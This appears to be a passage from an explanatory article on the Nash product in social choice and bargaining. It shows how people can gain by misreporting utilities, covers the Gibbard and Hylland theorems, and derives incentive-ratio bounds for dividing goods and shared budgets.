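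Ng defends the unweighted utilitarian sum instead. One of his arguments takes the smallest improvement a person can perceive as a unit that is the same for everyone. If people counted these units honestly, the size of their numbers would carry real information, and it would be a mistake to discard it, as the Nash product does. But an arbitrator can't verify Ann's count, so she could again gain by inflating it. The proposal is therefore better suited to determining what a benevolent observer with full information should maximize than to making decisions from people's reports.

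### Baselines computed from the utilities

Some decisions have no obvious outcome to use as the zero, and neither do rewards learned from human comparisons. One approach is to calculate a baseline from the utilities themselves.

*Multi-Dimensional Matching* (Aldridge, 2026) sets a baseline of this kind for markets that match people with objects such as school places or products. Each person's baseline is the average of their utilities for all the objects, which is what they could expect from a random assignment. If anyone falls below their baseline, the Nash product counts as zero. Subtracting a constant from all of a person's utilities lowers their baseline by the same amount, so their gains over it do not change. Multiplying the utilities by a positive constant rescales the gains and the baseline together, so it does not affect the choice either.

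For Ann and Ben, the averages over the three options are 5.67 and 6.33. A leaves Ben below his average and C leaves Ann below hers, so B wins with gains of 0.33 and 0.67. Ann can no longer profit from a false fallback, but the baseline now depends on what she reports about individual options. If she reports 3 instead of 1 for C, an option she dislikes, her average rises to 6.33, which is above her value for B and so rules B out. This does not get her A, which is still below Ben's average, but it shows that lies about single options can move a computed zero. Aldridge does not present the resulting matching mechanism as strategyproof, and gives an example in which one agent raises its utility from 6.04 to 6.38 by misreporting.

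Vartiainen (2007), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, lets the rule choose the reference point together with the solution. He extends Nash's four conditions to such pairs and proves that the only rule satisfying them all maximizes the product of the utility differences between the solution and the reference point, over all possible pairs. If Ann and Ben must agree on a lottery over A, B and C, the solution is B, and the reference point is a lottery that gives A with about 47 per cent probability and C otherwise. Ann cannot influence this choice by adding a constant to her utilities, because the constant cancels in the difference.

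### Adding a constant to every utility

Many people who use the product in practice handle zeros and negative numbers more simply, by adding the same positive constant to every utility before multiplying. With 10 added, honest reports from Ann and Ben give A a product of 20 × 12 = 240, B 16 × 17 = 272 and C 11 × 20 = 220. B still wins, a utility of zero no longer makes an option's product zero, and losses smaller than 10 become positive numbers.

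With the added constant, the Nash product is no longer scale invariant. If Ann multiplies her utilities by k and the arbitrator then adds 10, A scores 12(10k + 10) and B scores 17(6k + 10). A wins when 18k exceeds 50, so any factor above 2.78 gives Ann her favourite. With a factor of 3, for example, A beats B by 480 to 476.

An offset shrinks the ratios between a person's options. Adding 10 turns Ben's 7 and 2 into 17 and 12, so their ratio falls from 3.5 to 1.42. Ann's 10 and 6 become 20 and 16, and their ratio falls from 1.67 to 1.25. If Ann inflates her utilities before the offset is added, the offset becomes small by comparison and her ratio rises back towards 1.67, while Ben's stays at 1.42. For a general offset c above 5.5, her preferred option wins if she inflates her utilities by a factor larger than 5c/(4c − 22).

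| Number added to every utility | Factor Ann has to exceed to get A |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5.5 | No factor is large enough |
| 6 | 15 |
| 10 | 2.78 |
| 100 | 1.32 |
| Utilitarian sum | 1.25 |

As the offset grows, the rule behaves more like the utilitarian sum and becomes just as easy to exploit by inflation, but it gains some protection against false fallbacks. With 10 added, Ann has to claim a fallback above 6.4 to get A, up from 4.4 without an offset. The protection against vetoes is also only partial. If Ann reports zero for B, B's score falls to 170 instead of zero, which is still less than A's 240.

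A very low origin would also raise everyone's gains, but it preserves scale invariance because the origin is an outcome, so its utility changes along with the rest when Ann changes her scale. The offset stays at 10, but it can be made to follow her scale too. *Approximations for Allocating Indivisible Items with Concave-Additive Valuations* (2021) studies a smoothed Nash product in which each person effectively starts with a fixed fraction of the value they give their favourite item. If we apply this idea to Ann and Ben's options and set the fraction to one, both start with 10 and the honest scores are again 240, 272 and 220. When Ann triples her utilities, her starting amount rises to 30, all three scores triple and B still wins.

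*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) uses a fixed offset to evaluate groups of learning agents. In its game Escape Room, five agents each choose whether to stay put, pull a lever or stand at a door. An agent who pulls the lever loses 1 point. If at least three pull it at once, the door opens and everyone standing there earns 10. The best possible total is therefore 17, with two agents at +10 and three at −1. A Nash product that excluded losses would rule out this outcome and leave all five agents at zero.

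To avoid that, the researchers add 5 to each agent's average return and replace any remaining negative number with zero. They then add 1, take the geometric mean (the fifth root of the product for five agents), and subtract 1. A group that never escapes scores 5.00, and one in which the same two agents always leave scores 6.96. When the agents keep a record of who has been ahead and discount their own gains accordingly, they take turns at the lever. The total drops to 13.08, but the welfare score rises to 7.50 and even the worst-off agent ends with a net gain.

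Replacing negative numbers with zero hides the size of large losses. In Commons Harvest, another of the games, seven agents gather apples and can fire beams that deduct 50 points from the agent they hit. The offset there is zero, so once an agent's return is below zero, further losses do not lower the welfare score. One type of learner averaged a total of −1,604 and a welfare score of 15.0 over eight training runs, while another had a total of 657 and a score of only 5.6. The first type's totals varied enormously, so a few disastrous runs probably account for its average. Mohamed and colleagues also found that a control whose agents ignore one another had the highest score in this game, and they advise against reading the welfare score on its own.

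The rewards in these experiments come from the game, so no agent can gain by overstating them. The offset still matters, because the researchers used the welfare score to select training settings as well as to report results. With an offset of 14 instead of 5, the group in Escape Room whose roles never change would score 16.65. A group that earned 13.08 and divided it equally would score 16.62, so taking turns would no longer score higher.

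## Distorting the ratios between options

### Playing down the compromise

Suppose Ann and Ben agree on the baseline, so neither can lie about it. Ann can still distort the ratios between her options. If she reports honestly, the compromise B wins, which is worth 6 to her. If she instead reports utilities of 10, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, the products are 20, 14 and 10. A then wins, and her true utility rises from 6 to 10.

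To make A win, Ann has to claim that A is more than 3.5 times as good for her as B, because Ben values B 3.5 times as much as A. Her true ratio is 1.67. If she reports b for B, B's product is 7b and A's is still 20, so A wins when b is below 20/7, or about 2.86. She could also leave B at 6 and report more than 21 for A. In terms of lotteries, B is really as good to her as a 60 per cent chance of A, but she has to claim that it is worth less than about a 29 per cent chance. An arbitrator who sees only her report cannot refute this, since some people would honestly have those preferences.

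Under the utilitarian sum, Ann could make A win with a smaller lie. A's total is 12 and B's is b + 7, where b is the value Ann reports for B, so she only has to report less than 5.

The lie works just as well with two options. If we remove C, B still beats A by 42 to 20 when Ann is honest and loses by 14 to 20 when she reports 2 for it. When two people disagree about two options, the Nash product selects the option preferred by whoever claims the larger ratio. A normalized sum does better in this case. If each person's lowest utility is set to 0 and their highest to 1, everyone gives 1 to one option and 0 to the other, so the rule becomes a majority vote. Exaggeration gains nothing in such a vote, but the vote also ignores how strongly anyone feels.

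Ann takes a risk if she does not know Ben's utilities. Suppose they are really 0.5, 4 and 10. Honest reports give products of 5, 24 and 10, so B wins. If Ann submits 10, 2 and 1, she weakens B against C as well as against A. The products are then 5, 8 and 10, so C wins, which is worth 1 to her.

### Three votes for Ann

Ann can avoid that risk by stretching all her ratios together. One way is to report the cube of each utility, which turns 10, 6 and 1 into 1000, 216 and 1. The table compares this with her other reports when Ben's utilities are again 2, 7 and 10.

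| Ann's report | Product for A | Product for B | Product for C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 6, 1 (true) | 20 | 42 | 10 | B |
| 100, 60, 10 (multiplied by ten) | 200 | 420 | 100 | B |
| 10, 2, 1 (B played down) | 20 | 14 | 10 | A |
| 100, 36, 1 (squared) | 200 | 252 | 10 | B |
| 1000, 216, 1 (cubed) | 2,000 | 1,512 | 10 | A |

Squaring Ann's utilities is not enough to make A win here, but any power above about 2.45 is. Cubing them has the same effect as letting her vote three times. If three people with Ann's true utilities faced Ben, the product for A would be 10 × 10 × 10 × 2 = 2,000 and the product for B would be 6 × 6 × 6 × 7 = 1,512, as in the last row. The result is a weighted Nash product in which Ann has three quarters of the weight. Kıbrıs describes such weights as bargaining power, and *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining* (Kalai, 1977) connects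 them with bargains in which each side consists of several identical people.

Rescaling does not undo the cubing. If an arbitrator divides Ann's report by 100 to bring her top option back to 10, the report becomes 10, 2.16, 0.01, and A still appears to be 4.6 times as good as B. Maximizing the Nash product is equivalent to maximizing the sum of the logarithms of the utilities. Cubing Ann's utilities triples each of her logarithms, which gives her an influence over the outcome that she could not get by multiplying her utilities by a constant.

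In a single choice with positive utilities, cubing can never hurt Ann. It multiplies the product for each option by the square of her true utility for that option, so an option that was behind B can overtake it only if she truly likes it better than B. If Ben's utilities are 0.5, 4 and 10, for example, the cubed report gives 500, 864 and 10, so B still wins and Ann loses nothing. By the same reasoning, each higher power is at least as good for her as the one before. She needs no information about Ben to know that this exaggeration is safe.

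### Why a false order is unnecessary

None of these lies changes the order of Ann's options. When the rule picks a single option, she never has to misrank them, and we can prove this for any number of people and options.

Suppose that some report, however dishonest, would get Ann a target option T with a positive product. Let m be the product of everyone else's reported utilities for T, and M the largest such product for any option. Now suppose Ann reports 1 for T and for everything she likes at least as much, and a tiny positive number e for everything she likes less. T's product is then m, and the product of any option she likes less is at most e × M. If e is below m/M, all those options lose to T, so the winner must be T or something she likes at least as much.

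Ann's report ties some options but doesn't reverse the order of any. She can break the ties in the order of her true preferences, with differences too small to affect the argument, so that her whole reported ranking is honest. The same proof works for the utilitarian sum if she separates the two groups by a large enough difference instead of a large enough ratio.

Ann can also gain by distorting her ratios to favour an option other than A, her favourite. Suppose Ben vetoes A by reporting utilities of 0, 1 and 10 for A, B and C. If Ann reports honestly, the products are 0, 6 and 10, and C wins. If she reports 10, 9 and 0.1 instead, the products are 0, 9 and 1, so B wins and her true utility rises from 1 to 6.

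If everyone else gives Ann's favourite option a positive utility, she can always make it win. The last person to revise a report therefore has as much power under the Nash product as under the utilitarian sum. Under the product, Ann has to stretch the ratios between her numbers, while under the sum she can multiply them all by the same factor.

Knowing everyone's order of preference also does not help the arbitrator much. With ranked ballots, a false order is the only possible lie, so the arbitrator could detect any lie. But when people report utilities, they can keep the true order and still lie about how strongly they prefer one option to another. Misranking can benefit a person when the outcome is divisible, because a report then affects the shares as well as which option wins.

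### Ratios as attitudes to risk

When people bargain over a quantity, their order of preference is often obvious. In the European Union's tariff negotiation, for example, the candidate country wants a high tariff and the Union wants a low one. But each side can still lie about how its utility rises along the scale. If utilities are based on choices between lotteries, this means lying about its attitude to risk.

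Kıbrıs turns the negotiation into a game in which both sides declare a utility function and the Nash product sets the tariff t. The country can declare either t or its square root, √t. An even chance of a tariff of 1 or 0 is worth as much to the country as a guaranteed tariff of 0.5 under utility t, but only 0.25 under √t, so the square root describes a more risk-averse country. The Union has the corresponding choices and can also double its utilities.

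| Country declares | Union declares 1 − t | Union declares √(1 − t) | Union declares 2(1 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| √t | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

The first and last columns are the same because of scale invariance. Declaring a square root, by contrast, always leaves the side that does it worse off. If the country declares √t, the tariff drops from 0.5 to 0.33 or from 0.67 to 0.5, depending on what the Union declares.

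Taking the square root has the opposite effect to cubing, and gives the country half a vote. More generally, if the country declares t to the power a and the Union declares 1 − t to the power b, the product is largest where a/t = b/(1 − t), so the tariff is a/(a + b). If the country takes the square root and the Union declares 1 − t unchanged, the tariff is one third. The country gets a higher tariff by declaring a larger a, whatever b is.

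Kıbrıs credits the general result to Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler, who showed in 1981 that a bargainer does better when the opponent is replaced by someone with the same order of preference but more risk aversion. The result also holds for the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, although the tariff in this example moves less under that rule, to 0.38 if the country declares √t.

A bargainer should therefore appear as little risk-averse as possible. A utility function is concave if each further unit of a good adds no more utility than the one before, which is true for anyone who is risk-averse or risk-neutral. *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) studies two people who divide one good and may declare only concave functions. Whatever the other person declares, each does best by declaring a straight line, the least concave function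 available, so they split the good equally. Yakar Kannai had obtained the corresponding result for several goods in 1977, assuming that everyone's order of preference is public.

The arbitrator in this situation learns nothing about the bargainers' true attitudes to risk, and the equal split can favour the more risk-averse one. In an example from *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez, 2003), two people divide two goods. When a person receives the same share of both goods, the first person's utility is the square root of that share and the second's is the share itself. If both report honestly, the first person, who is more risk-averse, gets a third of each good. If both may declare any concave utility function, the second person cannot gain by lying, but the first can get half by claiming to be as tolerant of risk as the second.

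Gómez questions why someone willing to lie would stop at concave functions. If the Union declares √(1 − t), the country gets a tariff of 0.67 by declaring t. Using his method, the country can do better by declaring 1 − √(1 − t), the utility of a country that enjoys risk. The declared utilities then add up to 1 at every tariff, and their product is largest when both are one half, at a tariff of 0.75. Once such declarations are possible, declaring a straight line is no longer always best. In his example of the two goods, any division that gives the first person between a quarter and a half of everything can be stable, and whoever commits to a declaration first has an advantage.

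Lotteries also limit how far this exaggeration can go. Cubing never hurts the exaggerator when the bargainers must choose a single option, but it can when they can use lotteries. Suppose the country declares t³ and the Union declares 1 − t. If they had to choose a single tariff, the product would be largest at 0.75. But according to these declarations, both would do better with a coin toss between tariffs of 0 and 1, which gives each a declared utility of one half. If the country's true utility is √t, the coin toss is worth 0.5 to it, whereas an honest declaration would have produced a tariff of one third, worth 0.58.

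In some bargains, a person can also benefit from appearing more afraid of risk. In *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, Roth and Rothblum (1982) considered agreements that may leave someone worse off than no agreement. A more risk-averse person needs better terms to accept such an agreement. For example, suppose an investor and a partner start a venture that is equally likely to succeed or fail. Success brings 10, of which the investor receives x, and failure costs the investor 2 and the partner nothing. If both are risk-neutral, their average gains are (x − 2)/2 and (10 − x)/2, and maximizing the Nash product sets x at 6. If the investor claims to weigh losses twice as heavily as equal gains, the investor's average gain becomes (x − 4)/2, and x rises to 7. The claim lowers the investor's stated gain from every agreement by the same amount, so it works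 in the same way as a false fallback.

All of this assumes that the order of preference is public. When it is private, people can misreport it too. Kıbrıs notes in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (2002) that no one then has a declaration that is best whatever the others do.

### Gibbard's theorem

No rule that makes a single choice can respond to how strongly people feel without rewarding exaggeration. *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms* (Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues, 2016) gives a short proof. Suppose a rule picks one option when Ann reports utilities of 10, 6 and 1 for options A, B and C, and a different option when she reports 10, 2 and 1, while everyone else's reports stay the same. Both reports rank the options in the same order, so Ann prefers the same result whichever report is true. She will submit the report that leads to that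 result even if the other is true. A strategyproof rule that makes a single choice can therefore use only people's order of preference, not the ratios or differences between their utilities.

This argument applies to every such rule, including the Nash product, the utilitarian sum and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, even when there are only two options. Majority voting between two options is strategyproof, but it uses only how each voter ranks them.

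With three or more options, giving up intensities is not enough. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that every rule which picks one option from ranked ballots, without using chance, has at least one of these defects:

- Someone can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking.
- One person is a dictator, who always gets their favourite among the possible outcomes.
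- At most two outcomes are possible, however people vote.

The theorem assumes that people may have any order of preference. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, derived it from a more general result that does not require ballots to be rankings. That result covers any procedure in which each person chooses an action and the actions together determine the outcome without chance. If at least three outcomes are possible and everyone has, for each order of preference they might have, an action that is best whatever the others do, then one person is a dictator, meaning that for each outcome they have an action that guarantees it.

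Submitting a list of utilities is an action of this kind, so the general result applies to the Nash product. Ann is not a dictator, because no single report gets her A against every report Ben could submit. She can get A against any particular report that gives it a positive utility, but Ben can always respond with a smaller number for A. So at least one of the two must sometimes lack a report that is best whatever the other person submits. As we saw, Ann lacks one because a higher power is never worse for her than a lower one and is sometimes better.

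Scale invariance can do little to stop voters from distorting the ratios between options. *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* (2021) argues for scale invariance on the ground that voters can double their reports without penalty. They can also stretch a ratio without penalty, and the paper notes that some opportunity for strategic voting remains whenever there are more than two options.

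In the lecture slides *Allan Gibbard*, Vlek (2009) points out that the theorem does not imply that people can always manipulate, since they may know too little about the others or have too much integrity. Ignorance does little to prevent manipulation under the Nash product, though, because Ann can cube her utilities without knowing anything about Ben.

### Lotteries and Hylland's theorem

Gibbard's 1973 theorem doesn't cover rules that use chance. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, examined rules that turn rankings without ties into a probability for each option. If such a rule is strategyproof, meaning that no one can gain by misreporting their ranking, it must be a random mixture of rules that each belong to one of two types. In one type, only one person's ballot can affect the result, and in the other, only two fixed options can ever win. Examples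 include drawing one ballot at random and choosing its top option, and drawing two options at random and holding a majority vote between them. Gibbard called these examples unattractive.

If there are at least three options and the rule must never choose one that everybody ranks below another, only random dictatorship remains. Each person has a fixed chance of being picked, and the picked person's favourite wins. With equal chances, Ann and Ben face the same coin toss between A and C that their false vetoes led to, and both would be better off with B.

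These rules use only rankings, which leaves open whether a lottery that also uses utilities could do better. Aanund Hylland answered this in a paper from 1980 that he never published. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005), in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*, state his theorem and give a simpler proof. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2008) later replaced one step, which had exchanged two limits without justification. The theorem has the following conditions:

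- There are at least three options, and the rule turns everyone's reported utilities into a lottery over them.
- People may have any utilities, on a scale from 0 for their worst option to 1 for a unique best one, and they compare lotteries by average utility.
- Nobody can ever raise their average utility by misreporting.
- If everyone has the same favourite, that option wins for certain.

The only rules that meet all of these conditions are random dictatorships, which ignore everything in a report except the top option. This result applies to the Nash product once "no agreement" is added to Ann and Ben's list as a fourth option. The product selects their favourite if they share one, but with their honest reports it selects B, which is neither person's favourite. It is therefore not a random dictatorship, so somebody must sometimes be able to gain by lying, even when lotteries are available.

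Dutta and colleagues show how bad random dictatorship can be. In their example, 1,000 voters each have a different favourite, and all rank the same other option second. Random dictatorship never chooses that option, although every voter might like it almost as much as their favourite.

The theorem depends on its last condition. Ehlers and colleagues describe a strategyproof lottery for one person who ranks A above B and B above C. If the gap between A and B is larger than the gap between B and C, the person gets A or B with probability 1/4 each and C with probability 1/2. If it is smaller, they get B with probability 3/4 and C with probability 1/4. Ann's true utilities are 10, 6 and 1, so her gaps are 4 and 5, and an honest report gives her the second lottery, worth 4.75 on average. Pretending that A is far better than B would give her the first, worth only 4.5. Ann has reason to report intensity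 honestly because a chance of A comes with a higher chance of C. But the rule involves only one person, and she never gets her favourite for certain.

Such rules can still be useful. *Truthful approximations to range voting* (2013) studies strategyproof lotteries that approximate the highest total score, and finds that with three candidates the best ones that use intensities guarantee a closer approximation than any that use only rankings. But Ehlers and colleagues show that if small changes in a person's utilities may cause only small changes in the lottery, in a suitably strong sense, every strategyproof rule depends on the order of preference alone.

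Another way around Hylland's theorem is to assume that people cannot perceive very small differences in utility. Dutta and colleagues give a strategyproof rule for two people and three options that sometimes selects a compromise. If Ann and Ben can distinguish only steps of a quarter of their full range, the rule can give B a probability of up to 20 per cent and split the rest between A and C. On average Ann then gets 5.6 and Ben 6.2, barely more than the 5.5 and 6 they get from the coin toss. As the steps become finer, B's probability shrinks towards zero.

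A weaker standard of honesty requires only that telling the truth is best on average, given what a person believes about the others and provided that they are honest. Ehlers and colleagues show that the utilitarian sum fails even this standard under mild conditions. *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society* (2025) applies this standard to groups, such as homeowners' associations, that vote for or against a project and must treat all members alike. With at least three members, a rule that meets the standard and uses intensities can sometimes produce more total welfare than any rule that uses only votes for and against. But to keep members honest, each member's expected chance of getting the project must not depend on how strongly they claim to want it. The Nash product does not meet this condition, because claiming a larger ratio makes Ann more likely to win whenever she is unsure how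 large a ratio Ben will report.

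## Misranking when the outcome can be divided, and how much any lie can gain

### Claiming to prefer the other good

Ann never needs to report a false ranking to get what she wants in a single choice, but when people can divide the outcome, a false ranking may be the only lie that works. Suppose Ann and Ben share two goods, each of which they can split in any proportion. Each person spreads 100 points over the goods, and any fraction of a good is worth that fraction of its points. The baseline is getting nothing.

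| | Good 1 | Good 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's true values | 20 | 80 |
| Ann's true values | 60 | 40 |
| Ann's false report | 21 | 79 |

If both are honest, the Nash product is largest when Ann gets all of good 1 and Ben gets all of good 2, which gives them utilities of 60 and 80. Moving one per cent of good 2 to Ann would raise her utility by 0.4 (0.67 per cent) and lower Ben's by 0.8 (1 per cent).

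If Ann reports 21 and 79, she falsely ranks good 2 first. She still gets all of good 1, because Ben reports a slightly stronger preference for good 2 than she does. She also gets the share s of good 2 that maximizes the product (21 + 79s) × 80(1 − s). That share is 58/158, or about 37 per cent, so her true utility rises from 60 to about 74.7, while Ben's falls from 80 to 50.6.

Ann cannot gain here without misranking. As long as she reports at least 50 for good 1, she gets only good 1, as she would if she were honest. If she reports less than 50, she also gets some of good 2, and her share grows as her report for good 1 falls towards 20, so her utility can approach 75. If she goes below 20, good 1 passes to Ben and she is left with 62.5 per cent of good 2, which is worth 25 to her.

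The lie works because Ann understates the value of something she will get anyway. Ben hardly wants good 1, so she receives all of it whether she reports 60 or 21. The lower number makes her look badly off, and the Nash product gives more weight to people who have less. With good 1 alone, her utility appears to be 21, so one per cent of good 2 would raise it by 3.8 per cent instead of 0.67 per cent. Scale invariance does not prevent this, since a report of 210 and 790 would have the same effect.

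We can also see the lie as a way for Ann to pay less for good 1. The Nash product divides the goods as a market would if Ann and Ben each had 100 coins to spend and prices adjusted until everything was sold. Economists call this a Fisher market. With honest reports, each good costs 100 coins. After Ann's lie, good 1 costs 42 and good 2 costs 158, so she buys all of good 1 for 42 coins and spends the other 58 on part of good 2.

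Ann needs to know roughly what Ben wants. If his true values were 30 and 70, honesty would still give her 60. But her report of 21 and 79 would put more weight on good 2 than his, so she would lose good 1 and get 71 per cent of good 2, worth 28.6 to her. Under the utilitarian sum with no limit on reports, she could get both goods, worth 100, by multiplying her true values by ten.

### Disowning a project that others will fund

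Understatement is even more tempting when people share a budget for public projects, because everyone who likes a project benefits from it, whoever pays. Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (*Funding public projects*, 2021) explain that under the Nash product, people can gain by pretending to like popular projects less, or even by calling them unacceptable. They then appear to benefit very little, so the rule spends more on the other projects they like.

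*Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (Aziz, Lederer and Vollen, 2026) gives an example with four projects and 20 voters. Each voter lists the projects they approve of, and their utility is the share of the budget that goes to those projects.

| Number of voters | Projects they approve of |
|---|---|
| 1 (the voter who will lie) | X and Y1 |
| 1 | X and Y2 |
| 1 | X and Y3 |
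| 9 | X |
| 8 | Y1, Y2 and Y3 |

When everyone is honest, the Nash product gives X 57 per cent of the budget and each of the other projects 14.3 per cent, so the voter in the first row gets about 0.71. Aziz and colleagues derive an upper bound of 0.73 on this figure from a fairness condition that the Nash product meets.

Suppose this voter claims to approve only of Y1. The eight voters in the last row do not care how their money is split among Y1, Y2 and Y3, but Y1 now has a supporter who appears to approve of nothing else. Maximizing the Nash product therefore moves all of that money to Y1, which gets 45 per cent. X still gets 55 per cent, because eleven other voters approve of it. The liar actually approves of both projects, so their utility rises to 1.

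This lie works only because the project is public. Someone who denies wanting a private good usually does not receive it. Bei, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation*, cite a proof that when the Nash product is used to divide indivisible goods, and each person values each good at either 0 or 1, not even a group can gain by lying. With public projects, people whose values are all 0 or 1 can still gain from the lie above.

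By contrast, donors do not benefit from holding back money. Brandl and colleagues consider donors who contribute to a common pool, and use a Nash product that weights each donor by their contribution. They prove that if a donor adds one euro, spending on the projects that donor finds acceptable rises by at least one euro. It can rise by more, since the rule may also redirect other people's money. They base their case for the Nash product on this guarantee and deliberately set aside lies about preferences, citing Hylland's theorem.

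### The incentive ratio

We can measure the gain from a lie by dividing a person's true utility after lying by their utility when honest. The incentive ratio of a rule is the largest value this fraction can reach or approach over all people, preferences and lies. A strategyproof rule has an incentive ratio of 1. If someone gets nothing when honest and something when lying, the ratio is infinite. In the two-goods example, Ann's lie multiplies her utility by 74.7/60, or about 1.24.

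The concept comes from work on Fisher markets. *Incentive ratios of Fisher markets* (2012) showed that lying always multiplies a buyer's utility by less than 2 if utilities are linear, as Ann's and Ben's are, and that no lower limit holds. The limit is e^(1/e), about 1.445, for Cobb–Douglas utilities, which multiply powers of the amounts a buyer receives. *Incentive ratio* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2022) adds a limit of 2 for goods useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

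Chen and colleagues give an example in which the gain is small. Two buyers have equal budgets. The first cares three times as much about good B as about good A, and the second has the opposite tastes. If the first buyer claims to care about both goods equally, their utility rises from 0.57 to 0.59. Again the buyer plays down the good that the other buyer wants less, here good B.

Bei and colleagues extended the result to cake cutting, the standard model for dividing one good whose parts differ, such as land. People can then lie about where the valuable parts begin and end as well as how valuable they are, but the incentive ratio of the Nash product is still 2. Aziz and colleagues proved the same for shared budgets with any concave utilities. A person's utility is concave if a mixture of two budgets is worth at least as much to them as the corresponding average of the two budgets' utilities.

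| What people divide | Utilities | Incentive ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Goods in a Fisher market | Linear | 2 |
| Goods in a Fisher market | Fixed proportions | 2 |
| Goods in a Fisher market | Cobb–Douglas | 1.445 |
| A cake | Constant value within each of finitely many intervals | 2 |
| A shared budget | Any concave | 2 |

These limits depend on each person having a fixed amount of influence. *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies* (Polak, 2018) studies markets where people bring goods to trade instead of money. A lie can then change the prices of those goods, and so how much the liar can buy. In one example, a trader who owns all of one good pretends not to want the other good at all. The other good's price falls to zero, so its owner can buy nothing and the liar ends up with everything. Varying the other trader's tastes can make the liar's gain arbitrarily large.

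### Why nobody can do better than double

The 2026 proof by Aziz and colleagues goes as follows. Suppose n people share a budget. Let p be the outcome when everyone is honest and q the outcome after one person lies. For each person, we divide their true utility at q by their true utility at p. We want to show that the liar's ratio is below 2.

The proof starts from a pattern that Caragiannis and colleagues describe for divisible goods. When the outcome moves from p, which has the largest product, to any other outcome q, the winners' percentage gains never add up to more than the losers' percentage losses. If they did, a small step from p towards q would increase the product. Equivalently, the n ratios add up to at most n. Concavity matters here because it ensures that going a tenth of the way to q gives each person at least a tenth of the change from going all the way.

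Next we ask how much one person's presence can cost the others. Let w be the outcome that the Nash product selects if this person stays away. Moving from p to w cannot give the others percentage gains that add up to more than the absent person's percentage loss, and nobody can lose more than 100 per cent. The others' gains therefore add up to at most 100 per cent. The product of their utilities grows most if they share these gains equally, in which case it is multiplied by

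(1 + 1/(n − 1))^(n − 1).

This is 2 if there is one other person and 2.25 if there are two, and it approaches e as the number of others grows. One person's presence can therefore reduce the product of the others' utilities by a factor of at most e, whatever that person reports.

The product of the others' utilities is at most its value at w when the person is honest, and at least 1/e of its value at w when the person lies. Going from p to q therefore divides the others' product by at most e, so the product of their n − 1 ratios is at least 1/e.

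By Jensen's inequality, the average of the others' ratios is at least their geometric mean, which is the (n − 1)th root of this product. That root is at least e^(−1/(n − 1)), which is greater than 1 − 1/(n − 1), so the others' n − 1 ratios add up to more than n − 2. All n ratios add up to at most n, so the liar's ratio is less than 2.

If we use the exact factor instead of rounding it up to e, the same argument gives a limit of 2 − 1/n. With two people, each can therefore gain at most 50 per cent by lying, and can come very close to that. Suppose Ann values both goods at 50 and Ben values them at 1 and 99. Ann gets 50 if she reports honestly and 74.5 if she reports 2 and 98.

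The theorem is about budgets, but it also covers dividing goods, because we can treat each complete assignment of goods to people as a project and each division as a mixture of assignments. Ann and Ben's two goods can be assigned in four ways, and giving Ann all of good 1 and 37 per cent of good 2 is a mixture of two of them.

Aziz and colleagues also extend the proof to groups. In a group of any size that coordinates its lies, at least one member can at most double their utility, though others may gain more. For Fisher markets, *Incentives for Strategic Behavior in Fisher Market Games* shows that a group can gain at most a factor of 1/(1 − m), where m is the largest share of any good that the group obtains. A group that never obtains more than a tenth of any good can therefore gain at most about 11 per cent. The paper also finds that an individual's possible gain shrinks as their largest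 share of any good does, which suggests that lying matters less in large markets.

### Whether another rule could do better

A limit of 2 is weak protection if another rule has a lower one. A rule that ignores the ballots and divides the budget equally among the projects is strategyproof, but it funds projects nobody wants. Aziz and colleagues show that mixing the Nash product with this equal division can bring the incentive ratio as close to 1 as we like. But the equal division has to make up most of the mixture to reduce the ratio noticeably, so the mixture loses the qualities that made the Nash product attractive.

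Among rules that keep some of those qualities, 2 is the best possible. Aziz and colleagues prove that the incentive ratio is at least 2 for every rule in each of these classes, even with approval ballots:

- Rules that guarantee average fair share. If a group of voters all approve of some common project, their average utility must be at least the group's share of the electorate.
- Rules that maximize a sum of transformed utilities, using the same increasing and strictly concave function for everyone. The logarithm gives the Nash product.
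- Efficient rules that spend on each group's approved projects at least the group's share of the electorate, provided that they ignore the names of voters and projects and do not change the result when voters stop approving of projects that got no money.

Surprisingly, a rule that maximizes a sum of transformed utilities can fail to be even nearly strategyproof when the transformation is so slight that the rule is almost the same as the utilitarian sum, which is strategyproof on approval ballots. The proof uses elections in which exactly half the voters approve each project. The total utility is then the same however the budget is spent, so even the slightest concavity makes the rule give every voter a utility of one half.

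In the version with six voters and five projects, this means splitting the budget between two projects, X1 and X2. One voter approves of everything except X1. If this voter falsely claims not to approve of X2, which two other voters depend on, the liar's true utility rises from 0.5 to at least 0.75 under any rule in the class, and to 0.83 under the Nash product. In larger elections of the same kind, the gain approaches a factor of 2.

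Three other rules for dividing a budget do much worse. The incentive ratio grows in proportion to the number of projects under the egalitarian rule, and to the number of voters under the maximum payment and fair utilitarian rules. The egalitarian rule here is leximin, which puts the worst-off voter first. The maximum payment rule gives each voter an equal share of the budget, assigns the most popular project the shares of all its supporters, and repeats this with the remaining voters. The fair utilitarian rule works similarly but gives extra weight to voters whose shares it has not yet spent.

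Under the maximum payment rule, a voter can gain by claiming to like more projects than they do. In one example with 24 voters, one voter likes only project c, which gets 2/24 of the budget because the most popular project, b, takes the shares of many voters who also like c. If this voter also approves of a, then a ties with b and wins the tie-break. The voters who like both b and c can then fund c, which receives 11/24.

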